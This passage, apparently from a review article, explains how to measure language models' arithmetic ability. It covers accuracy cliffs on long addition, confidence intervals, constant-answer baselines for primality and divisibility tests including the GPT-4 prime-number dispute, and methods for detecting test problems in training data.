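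If that caused the cliff, the answers within a batch would tend to be right or wrong together. Hou and colleagues measured this tendency and found practically none in Claude Sonnet 4's additions, yet the constant-rate formula failed badly there too. But batching also makes the reply about ten times as long, which could raise the error rate without making the answers right or wrong together.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, avoided both difficulties by sending one question per prompt, usually with 200 prompts for each size. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks and also found that a constant independent error rate fitted the results poorly, so batching alone doesn't explain the sharp fall in accuracy.

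They propose that a model pays a little attention to digits it should ignore. The resulting errors add up as the input gets longer, but the model still chooses the right token until the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r, and a number q that counts the directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

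where c is the length of the numbers. With r = 0.004, accuracy is 92% at 10 digits, 46% at 20 and 14% at 40. These parameters are close to the ones they fitted to DeepSeek R1's additions.

The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It fitted again with a prompt to split both numbers into digits, pair them up and add each pair. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that without these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro may use different methods for numbers of different lengths. But pairing the digits could also prevent misalignments, which were this model's most common error in *AI-rithmetic*, so the better fit is only weak evidence that the model switches methods.

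### How precise 100 problems are

Before interpreting the shape of a curve, we need to know how far each point could be off by chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true accuracy in 95% of repeated tests. For n independent problems with a measured accuracy of a, the textbook formula is a ± 1.96√(a(1 − a)/n). For 100 correct answers out of 100, this formula gives an interval of zero width, even though the model could still fail on other problems.

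Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests with 100 questions and found that the textbook intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs between

(a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. It gives these ranges:

| Right answers | 95% Wilson interval |
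|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |

For the two invented models above, 100 problems would usually be enough to tell the curves apart at 50 or 150 digits, but at 100 digits the curves are nearly the same, and even thousands of problems would hardly help. A tester can learn more about the shape of the curve by using most of the problems on either side of the halfway point.

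These intervals assume independent problems, so they are too narrow when the answers in a batch tend to be right or wrong together. Hou and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of problems by a factor estimated from the data. For GPT-5 on letter replacement, the factor was 4.2, so 100 problems counted as about 24 independent ones, and the interval around 50% widens to 31–69%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for groups of related questions can more than triple the standard error, and with it the width of the interval. The simplest solution is to send one problem per prompt.

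### The size at 50% accuracy

The size at which accuracy crosses 50% summarizes a curve well in one number, because it hardly depends on which formula is fitted. Hou and colleagues fitted four formulas with a cliff to each of their 19 curves. The 50% lengths typically agreed to within 6%, and always to within 15%. The formulas fitted about equally well, and their main formula was the best on only three curves.

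A slope depends on where we measure it, so it is less stable than the halfway length, the length at which accuracy is 50%. The invented model with a growing error rate loses 11 percentage points between 10 and 50 digits, but 39 points between 50 and 100. A slope also combines the chance errors of at least two measurements. The halfway length is less sensitive to such errors because the curve is steep there. If we misjudged the same model's accuracy at 100 digits by 10 points, our estimate of the halfway length would shift by only about 10 digits. Balter and colleagues found that the input format more often shifts the curve than makes it steeper, so the halfway length also captures most of the format's effect.

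The 50% length doesn't show how large a number a model can handle reliably. Both invented models reach 50% at about 100 digits, but the one with a constant error rate falls below 90% at 15 digits and the other at 44. Also reporting the size at which accuracy falls to 90% or 99% would help anyone who needs dependable answers, though measuring it takes more problems.

The length at which accuracy falls to 50% also depends on the test conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 50% on addition at 79 digits in Hou and colleagues' test, but the parameters that Raju and Netrapalli fitted give a 50% length of about 20 digits. The prompts differed, and other settings may have differed too, so models can't be reliably ranked by comparing 50% lengths from different studies.

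### Slips and heuristics can produce the same curve

Other heuristics besides the lookahead rule can have an accuracy curve like that of a procedure with slips. For example, a program might add perfectly except that it fails whenever three adjacent pairs of digits each sum to 9. With random digits, such a run starts at about 0.09% of columns, so the program would get about 41% of 1,000-digit sums right. A program that used the school method but slipped at random in 0.09% of columns would also get 41% right, and the two curves would be almost identical at every other length.

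A sharp drop in accuracy also doesn't show whether the model follows a correct procedure. The error rate per step could grow with length because the model follows a correct procedure but reads the wrong digits, or because it uses a heuristic that becomes less reliable with more digits. Repeating the same sums would distinguish the two, because only the heuristic would fail on the same sums every time.

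## Testing divisibility, primes and common factors

A model can score well on yes-or-no questions such as "Is 4738 divisible by 7?" without doing any arithmetic, because "no" is right far more often than "yes". A guess at the answer to a long sum or product is almost never right. The work also grows differently with the size of the numbers for each kind of question, because each has its own procedure.

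### Five procedures

To check whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, we only need its last digit, because 10 and its higher powers are divisible by both, so the check is no harder for a thousand-digit number than for a two-digit one.

To test whether a number is divisible by 3 or 9, we add up its digits. Every power of ten is one more than a multiple of 9, so a number and its digit sum leave the same remainder when divided by 3 or 9. The digits of 4738 sum to 22, which is not a multiple of 3, so 4738 isn't either. The test uses every digit, so it takes more work as the number gets longer.

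For 7, long division always works. We read the digits from left to right and keep only the remainder r. To bring down the next digit d, we calculate

new r = (10r + d) mod 7

When 4738 is divided by 7, the 4 leaves a remainder of 4. Bringing down the 7 makes 47, which leaves 5. Bringing down the 3 makes 53, which leaves 4, and bringing down the 8 makes 48, which leaves 6. So 4738 is not divisible by 7. With seven remainders and ten digits, a model needs to know only 70 cases, compared with 200 for column addition. The remainder also moves from left to right, the direction in which a model writes, whereas a carry moves from right to left.

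A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, and a composite number has other factors. The simplest way to tell them apart is trial division, which means dividing the number by each prime up to its square root. The square root of 437 is about 20.9, so we try 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The first seven leave remainders of 1, 2, 2, 3, 8, 8 and 12, but 19 leaves 0, so 437 = 19 × 23 is composite. None of the eight primes divides 439, so it is prime.

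The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds it by dividing the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until a division comes out exactly. For 21385 and 2961:

21385 = 7 × 2961 + 658

2961 = 4 × 658 + 329

658 = 2 × 329 + 0

The last divisor, 329, is the answer, and we found it without factoring either number. A textbook, *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025), calls factoring and finding common divisors "related but very different" problems. For two random numbers of the same length, Euclid's algorithm takes about two divisions per digit, but nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer.

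These differences suggest a way to test whether a model follows the procedures or recalls facts about particular numbers. As numbers get longer, a model that follows the procedures should stay equally accurate for 2 and 5 but become less accurate for 3, 7 and 9, while a model that relies on recall should become less accurate for every divisor.

### What the same reply to every question scores

Six out of seven whole numbers are not multiples of 7, so always answering "no" is right 86% of the time. A model's score means little until we compare it with this constant-answer baseline.

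| Question about random numbers | Constant answer | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Is it divisible by 2? | Either | 50% |
| Is it divisible by 3? | No | 67% |
| Is it divisible by 7? | No | 86% |
| Is it divisible by 9? | No | 89% |
| Is this five-digit number prime? | Composite | 91% |
| What is the greatest common divisor of this pair? | 1 | 61% |

The last figure may be surprising, since the answer could be any number. Two random numbers are both even a quarter of the time, both multiples of 3 a ninth of the time, and so on. The chance that they share no prime factor is therefore

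3/4 × 8/9 × 24/25 × 48/49 × … = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

A model can do even better by looking at the last digits. It can get 79% of random pairs right by answering 10 when both numbers end in 0, 5 for other pairs of multiples of 5, 2 for other pairs of even numbers, and 1 for all remaining pairs.

For primality, the baseline rises as the numbers get longer, because primes become rarer. The work rises much faster.

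| Digits | "Composite" is right | Most trial divisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 4 |
| 3 | 84% | 11 |
| 4 | 88% | 25 |
| 5 | 91% | 65 |
| 10 | 96% | 9,592 |

A size sweep with random numbers could therefore show accuracy rising with length even if the model always answers "composite".

### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

The best-known test of this kind has this flaw. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether 500 numbers were prime, with instructions to think step by step. They reported that accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse.

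But all 500 numbers were prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) and tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. On a list of primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, though neither can tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were "equally awful" at the task, and that their behavior had changed without any sign of lost ability.

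Chen and colleagues then revised their paper. They kept 500 primes and added 500 random composites between 1,000 and 20,000, so that a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

| Model version | Asked for only the answer | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 60.4% | 76.2% |

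GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. In June it labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it was right about nearly every composite but only 2.4% of the primes. It had also stopped writing out steps, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4.

The 84% score in March may be consistent with the finding that this version was only guessing, because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out every number with a factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. Among all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 67% end in an even digit or a 5. A model that calls those composite and everything else prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, scoring 84% on the revised test. On the test without small factors, it would call every number prime.

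This rule would therefore produce both results, though the March version can't have followed it strictly, since it labeled a few primes composite. It also seems to have needed written steps even for a check this simple. When asked for only the answer, it scored 59.6%, far below what a last-digit check would score.

The replies support this explanation. For 16450, the March version correctly stopped after noting that the number was even. For 19997, it listed the 33 odd primes up to 139 that it had to check, then stated that none of them divided the number. Chen and colleagues present this as correct reasoning, while Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model listed the divisions but never did them. The second reading seems right to me, because a model that would answer "prime" regardless could write the same text without dividing anything.

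The model wrote that 4323 / 3 is "1441 with a remainder", but 3 × 1441 is exactly 4323, so there is no remainder. The model chose the right check and found the right quotient, but drew the wrong conclusion. It may have slipped while following a real procedure, or it may have fitted the step to an answer it was already likely to give. Chen and colleagues inspected only eight numbers by hand, and the model reached the right verdict on seven of them. A sample of eight is too small to decide between these explanations.

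GPT-3.5's results also show a scoring problem. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason to the correct conclusion that 17077 is prime, but the scorers counted the "No" as its answer. By June it usually reasoned first and answered last, which accounts for at least some of its improvement.

### Stating a rule and applying it

A model may know how to check for a factor and still get the check wrong, as GPT-4 did with 4323. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of integers based on residue classes via modern deep learning algorithms*, tested only whether models know how to check. They asked four models how to tell whether a number is divisible by each prime up to 31, and judged whether each reply was correct and informative.

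The three open models, GPT-J-6B, LLaMA-7B and Falcon-40B, failed for primes from 7 onward and often gave wrong rules for smaller primes too. ChatGPT did much better, but from 23 onward it only suggested the programming operator modulo, which returns the remainder of a division. Wu and colleagues call such answers correct but uninformative. One rule for 23 is to remove the last digit, multiply it by 7, add the result to what is left, and check whether the sum is divisible by 23. For 391, this gives 39 + 7 = 46, which is 2 × 23, so 391 is divisible by 23.

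These results don't measure whether the models can divide. A model may do long division correctly without being able to state the rule for 23, or it may state the digit-sum rule correctly and then add the digits wrong. Many school textbooks give the rules for small divisors, so stating them is probably a matter of recall, but applying them to a random twenty-digit number can't be.

*Computational Experiments in Number Theory* (2025) comes closer to separating the two, with thirty tasks that asked Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct for a classical algorithm and thirty that asked for a calculation. It tested each task with nine kinds of hint. Average scores on measures such as accuracy, coherence and clarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.91 for algorithms and from 0.73 to 0.93 for calculations. The paper emphasizes that for every problem, at least one hint gave an accuracy of 0.95 or more. But choosing the best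 of nine hints after seeing the scores makes any model look better, and a user doesn't know in advance which hint will work. The paper also doesn't report separate scores for small and large numbers.

### The Numberland primality test

Rahman (2025), in *Large Language Models in Numberland*, gave five models 100 short problems, 25 of which asked whether a number of 1 to 54 digits was prime. Rahman ran the test three times on each model around New Year 2025. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did best on the primality questions, while the smaller o1-mini dropped to about the level of Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Those three did only slightly better on primality than on a set of advanced calculations, where they scored between 53% and 64%.

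*A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) lists all 25 numbers, 19 of which are prime. Always answering "prime" would therefore score 76%, so four of the five models probably scored close to this baseline or below it.

Models often failed to recognize large primes, except for the famous Mersenne primes, which have the form 2ᵖ − 1. They recognized these regardless of size, but they also tended to call other numbers of the same form prime, such as 2²⁷ − 1, which is 7 × 19,173,961. The models seem to have used the heuristic that numbers written this way are prime, possibly combined with recall of the famous cases. A model that used trial division would find the factor 7 almost at once.

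The list hardly tests whether models can recognize ordinary composites, because five of its six composites have the form 2ⁿ − 1 and the sixth is 361, which is 19 × 19. Rahman also copied some of the long primes from Wikipedia. No model could check a 54-digit number by trial division, so a correct answer there has to come from recall, a guess or some other method, such as running code, which the prompts did not forbid. The paper lists Claude's version as Sonnet 3.7, which came out only in February 2025, so it is unclear which Claude model was tested.

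The sample is also very small. For 19 right answers out of 25, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 57% to 89%. Running the test three times reduces the noise from sampling replies, but it doesn't add new numbers to the sample.

### Common divisors and factors since 2025

There are tests of addition at every length from 1 to 100 digits, but there seem to be no comparable tests of prompted models on divisibility, remainders, primality or common divisors. We have only a few results from broader tests.

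The clearest example is *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which generated common-divisor problems at five levels of difficulty, with 100 test problems per level. Level 1 used numbers with 4 to 7 digits, level 3 used 15 to 20, and level 5 used 25 or more. Before extra training, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 6% right at level 3 and 3% at level 5. Training on easier problems raised the level 3 score to only 10% and left the level 5 score at 3%.

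These scores are far below the 61% that always answering "1" would get on random pairs, but the paper's pairs were not random. Its examples include 1290 and 64715, whose greatest common divisor is 215, and the pair from the Euclid example above, 21385 and 2961, whose greatest common divisor is 329. Such large common divisors would be very rare by chance, so the generator evidently builds them in. This is good practice because it makes "1" a bad guess, but it also makes the problems shorter. Dividing 21385 and 2961 by 329 leaves 65 and 9, and Euclid's algorithm takes the same number of steps on either pair. The model therefore has to do fewer divisions than the number of digits alone suggests.

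*OMEGA* also tests models on finding the second-largest prime factor of numbers such as 62033 (17 × 41 × 89), with difficulty set by the size of the answer. This is a better test than asking whether a number is prime, because a model can't score well by giving the same reply every time. Four stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, generally started near 100% and got worse as problems became harder, but this trend is for the whole benchmark, not factoring alone.

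*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests when models should use tools, has a similar limitation. It includes primality and factoring questions with small numbers, three-digit numbers, and numbers of five or six digits. Without tools, six open models averaged 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones. But these averages cover 18 kinds of task, some of which ask about invented facts that no model could know, so we can't infer from them how the models did on primes. Two of the sample questions also use famous numbers: 8191, the Mersenne prime 2¹³ − 1, and 104729, the ten-thousandth prime.

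*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) reports several attempts by Qwen3-8B to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, a 27-digit number. In one attempt, the model gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. In another, it rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens, and in a third it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens without an answer.

Working with remainders makes this problem easier than it looks. Dividing 2019 by 97 leaves 79. Squaring and taking the remainder three times gives 33, then 22, then 96, which is the remainder of 2019⁸. Adding 1 makes 97, so 97 is a factor of 2019⁸ + 1. The same steps with 353 leave 296, so 353 is not a factor. The unfinished reply was checking 43 when it ran out of tokens, and it had the wrong remainder, 14 instead of 41, though either remainder rules out 43. The different outcomes look more like slips in a procedure than a fixed heuristic,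 but this is only one question, and the paper chose it to illustrate the three outcomes.

Even models trained to factor numbers often fail. In *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026), trained models solved about 15.5% of problems in which both prime factors had 16 binary digits (below 65,536). When the factors had 24 or more binary digits, the models made almost no progress. They still predicted about 73% of the factors' binary digits correctly, but by the paper's calculation, a model can reach this level without factoring.

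None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026. A model that can multiply twenty-digit numbers should be able to do the 65 short divisions that confirming a five-digit prime may take, but this is an inference from a different task. It could be checked with little compute by testing models on numbers of increasing size.

### Building a test that guessing can't pass

The correct answer should be "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, and the tester should report accuracy on each half separately. An overall score of 51% could come from a model that guesses at random or one that almost always gives the same answer. Scores of 2% on primes and nearly 100% on composites show that the model calls almost every number composite.

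Balance alone is not enough for primality, as the last-digit rule that earns 84% shows. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the composites should end in these digits too. They should also be about as large as the primes, and the tester should group them by smallest prime factor:

| Smallest prime factor | Example | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4323 = 3 × 1441 | One digit sum |
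| 7 to 13 | 4739 = 7 × 677 | A few short divisions |
| 17 to 29 | 4811 = 17 × 283 | Up to ten divisions |
| 31 or more | 4757 = 67 × 71 | Up to 19 divisions |
| None: the number is prime | 4751 | All 19 divisions |

If a model recognizes composites with a factor of 3 but labels those in the fourth row prime, it is relying on easy checks and a default guess. A model that carries out trial division should do about equally well on all the composites, because it only has to get one division right, the one that reveals a factor. It may do worse on primes. If each division has a 1% chance of wrongly showing no remainder, the model gets only 83% of primes like 4751 right, because it has to do 19 divisions and any of them could produce a false factor.

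A prompt that asks whether a number is prime should also ask for a factor if it is not. Loukides (2023), in *Getting the Right Answer from ChatGPT*, multiplied two eight-digit primes and asked ChatGPT whether the product, 9999960800038127, was prime. ChatGPT correctly answered that it was not, but wrongly gave 29 as a factor, an error that a yes-or-no test would have missed. When Loukides asked it to reconsider, it offered 193, 518401 and 3215031751, none of which is a factor either. The last number is well known from descriptions of the Miller–Rabin primality test, which ChatGPT had just mentioned, so it may have come from memory.

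For divisibility, the tester can ask for the quotient and remainder, as in 4738 = 7 × 676 + 6. If all seven remainders are equally common in the test, a guess at the remainder is right one time in seven. Primes are harder to check this way because they have no factor to show. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a list of the remainders for every possible factor would be clear evidence that the model had done the work, and a program can check such a list quickly. The list requires written steps, so a tester who wants direct answers can ask only for the smallest prime factor, which is the number itself if it is prime.

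Greatest-common-divisor problems are best built from the answer. The tester picks the divisor g and two numbers with no common factor, such as 65 and 9, and multiplies both by g. The tester can then vary the size of the answer and the number of steps in Euclid's algorithm independently. The model should also give both quotients. If it answers 47 for 21385 and 2961, the quotients are 455 and 63, which are both divisible by 7, so 47 is a common divisor but not the greatest.

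Software can generate new problems of most of these kinds. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators with adjustable difficulty, including one for prime factorization. By default, that generator uses numbers from 2 to 1,000, which allows only 999 different questions. A model could have seen them all, so a tester should raise the upper limit.

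## Checking whether the test cases were in the training data

The most direct way to check for recalled answers is to search the training text for the test problems. Usually only the developer can do this, and GPT-3's developers did it in 2020.

### GPT-3's sums and the search for them

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 2,000 random problems of each kind. The table shows how often it answered exactly right with several solved examples in the prompt and with none. The scores without examples come from a reprint in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

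| Digits in each operand | Addition, no examples | Addition, several examples | Subtraction, no examples | Subtraction, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 100% | 58.0% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 80.2% | 48.3% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 25.5% | 7.5% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 0.65% | 9.3% | 0.8% | 9.9% |

Given several examples, GPT-3 also got 29.2% of two-digit multiplication problems right, and 21.3% of problems that combine operations on single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5).

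The researchers then searched the training data for the three-digit problems in two forms, "147 + 255 =" and "147 plus 255". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, and concluded that GPT-3 could have memorized only a trivial fraction of its correct answers. The model got about 1,600 of the additions right, so the 17 matches could account for at most about 1% of them. If the sample was typical, the training data contained roughly 7,000 of the 810,000 three-digit additions in these two forms.

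The scores are further evidence that GPT-3 was not recalling answers. The search found fewer subtraction problems than addition problems, yet GPT-3 did better at three-digit subtraction than at three-digit addition. It did much worse at two-digit multiplication than at three-digit addition, though there are only 8,100 two-digit multiplication problems and people have long printed the answers in tables. A model that relied on remembered answers should have done better at addition than at subtraction, and better still at multiplication.

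But a search for two forms misses many others. The same sum could appear as "147+255" without spaces, as "the sum of 147 and 255", as "255 + 147", or as two figures and a total in a table of accounts. Nobody can list every way to write a sum, so a search can't prove that a problem is absent from the text. The researchers also searched only for three-digit problems, not for the two-digit sums, which GPT-3 got 100% right and could most easily have memorized.

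"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, and interprets this as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation instead of remembering a table. These errors are evidence against recall, because few texts would contain those particular wrong sums. However, a heuristic that looks only one column ahead also misses carries, so the errors don't show that GPT-3 followed a procedure.

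### Searching the data of open models

A few developers now publish all their training text, and tools can search it quickly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow, so a program can look up a phrase as in a dictionary. Checking a reply of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

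In one example, the model solved a competition problem, and the tool found one step of the solution word for word in the fine-tuning data. The step calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, a standard textbook calculation that the model could have done without having seen it before. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the output.

In November 2026, Dalton searched 2.58 million fine-tuning records for the additions used to test Olmo 3. Removing repeats left 98 different sums at each length.

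| Digits in each operand | Sums found in the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|
| 2 | 76 of 98 |
| 4 | 1 of 98 |
| 6 | 0 of 98 |

The only four-digit match was 9999 + 1 = 10000, which is hardly a typical four-digit sum.

When asked for only the answer, the first fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 got 79.1% of 383 problems right, including repeats. Only 128 of these were two-digit problems, so it must have got at least 175 of the 255 longer ones right. Given the counts above, it can't have recalled most of those answers from the fine-tuning data in this form.

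The model could still have seen the test cases in pretraining, which the search did not cover. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), cites evidence that models memorize most strongly near the end of training, so it makes sense to search the fine-tuning data first. But the pretraining text is far larger. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) estimates how often sums of two numbers below 100 occur in an open pretraining collection. It counts only the form "x + y =" and treats the result as a lower bound.

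### Reworded problems

Olmo 3's data also shows that a search for matching phrases can miss many reworded test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training items that match a test item in content but not in wording. They searched all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data, first with a program that compares meanings and then with a language model as judge. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition tasks. When they ran the filters that developers use to remove test items from training data, no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

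Such filters are even less suited to arithmetic. One developed for GPT-3 looks for shared runs of 13 words, but "147 + 255 = 402" has only five, even if each symbol counts as a word. Approximate search, which *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) performs on collections of a trillion tokens or more, finds test questions that exact search misses. But with numbers, a near match is usually a different problem. For example, changing 147 + 255 to 147 + 256 changes the answer.

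The idea of a duplicate in content is also hard to apply to arithmetic. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the training item poses a more general problem. By that definition, a lesson on long addition would duplicate every addition problem. The test would then count as contaminated for a model that learned to add from the lesson, even though the test is meant to measure whether the model has learned to add.

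### Familiar numbers

Even if a problem is not in the training data, the numbers in it may appear there often. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether this frequency affects accuracy. They used three open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in the Pile, and how often two numbers appeared within five words of each other.

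The test questions had the form "What is 24 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second was from 1 to 50. The researchers sorted the first numbers by how often they occurred in the Pile, and subtracted the accuracy for the rarest tenth from the accuracy for the most common tenth. These are the results for GPT-J-6B, the largest of the three models:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Multiplication accuracy | Gap between common and rare numbers | Addition accuracy | Gap between common and rare numbers |
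|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 18.0 points | 1.6% | 8.4 points |
| 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 points | 88.6% | 16.4 points |

When the researchers instead sorted the multiplication problems prompted with two examples by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer, the accuracy gap was 89.9 percentage points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the training data.

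Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 percentage points. They also object to the GPT-3 paper's search for whole phrases, because it can't detect an effect of single numbers.

The gap shows that accuracy is higher for numbers that appear more often in the training data, but not that the model stored whole answers. The count for 24 includes dates, prices and times of day, few of which involve multiplication. The model might process 24 more reliably because it has seen it more often, which would help with any method of multiplying. Stored answers would also produce a gap, since people presumably write out more multiplications with common numbers.

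Some of the gap probably comes from how hard the numbers are to multiply, rather than how familiar they are. The most common tenth contains about ten numbers, probably including 1, 2 and 10, while the rarest tenth probably contains numbers like 87. Multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87, however often each appears in the training data. The researchers make no causal claim and say they may not have ruled out other explanations. The comparison of 23 with 24 is more convincing because the numbers are nearly the same size, but it is only one pair.

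The effect can disappear on some tasks. To convert decades to years, for example, the model only has to put a 0 at the end of the number. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 99.6% of these conversions right, and the gap was zero.

A tester can separate familiarity from difficulty by comparing familiar and unfamiliar numbers that have the same digits. For example, 365 is familiar as the number of days in a year, while 356 has no such common use. Multiplying each by the same random numbers requires the same single-digit products, though the carries can differ. If a model does consistently better with the familiar number across many such pairs, familiarity is the likely reason.

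### Tracing an answer to training documents

Counting numbers or phrases doesn't show which texts a model's answer depends on. In principle, we could remove one document from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether the same answer became less probable. But this would take a new training run for every document.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the result without retraining. They used influence functions, which calculate how a small change in the weight given to a document x would affect the answer:

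influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and L is its error in predicting the document. The gradient ∇L is the direction of change in the weights that increases this error fastest, so training on the document pushes them the opposite way. H describes how the total training error curves around the current weights, and its inverse converts that push into an estimated change in the weights. If f is the logarithm of the answer's probability, ∇f gives the effect of that change on the answer. A score of 1 means the document makes the answer about 2.7 times as probable.

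The researchers applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Scoring all the pretraining text for one question would have taken about as much computing as pretraining, so they used a sample of 5 million passages, about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model's mathematical questions included two-step calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7, which it answered by writing out the steps.

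For the smaller model, the 500 most influential passages contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. A lack of mathematical answers in the sample does not explain this gap. For 13 of the 20 two-step calculations, a search of part of the sample found passages outside the 500 most influential that contained the result of a step.

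The influential passages for mathematical questions often contained worked solutions to similar problems with different numbers. For questions about the slope of a line, many contained the formula or a short program to calculate it. A passage that helped with one question tended to help with others of the same type, which was mostly not true for factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combine knowledge of procedures from many documents instead of retrieving answers.

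This is better evidence about the overall method than about the arithmetic in each step. The scores cover the whole reply, which for (7 − 4) × 7 is mostly words such as "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses". A passage could score highly by making this wording more probable, without affecting how the model calculates 3 × 7. The researchers found that the formatting of the steps explained some of the similarity between questions.

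A single document's score can also be low because many other documents contain the same fact. Thousands of documents probably contain 3 × 7 = 21, so removing any one of them would have little effect, even if the model had memorized the product. The absence of such documents from the top 500 is therefore weak evidence that the model calculates single-digit products rather than recalling them.

The researchers acknowledge that they might have missed rare but important documents because they scored only a sample, though they consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics. They also left out the fine-tuning data, where a developer might have put many practice sums.

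*Under the Influence* (2026) objects that studies of this kind don't explicitly verify that high-scoring documents have the property that matters, and not another feature that occurs alongside it. In one check, Ruis and colleagues removed the highest-scoring documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. But this check tested fine-tuning, and their conclusion is about pretraining.

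### Newly generated problems

A tester can write new problems instead of tracing old ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* because they suspected that the Qwen2.5 models had been trained on MATH-500, a popular set of 500 mathematics problems. To check, they gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often a model wrote the rest exactly. They repeated the test with a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5.

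| Model | MATH-500 problems completed exactly | LiveMathBench problems completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.4% | 0% |

Given only the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly. This is strong evidence that many of them were in its training data. In the last two rows, Qwen3-14B, the chat version of Qwen3-14B-Base, completed far fewer problems than the base model. Further training seems to have made it less likely to continue the text, so a low score from a chat model doesn't show that the problems were absent from its training data.

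The same test can work on a published list of arithmetic problems. If a model receives the start of a problem, such as "4738 ×", and often continues with the second number from the list, it has probably seen the list, because a random four-digit guess would be right only once in 9,000 tries on average.

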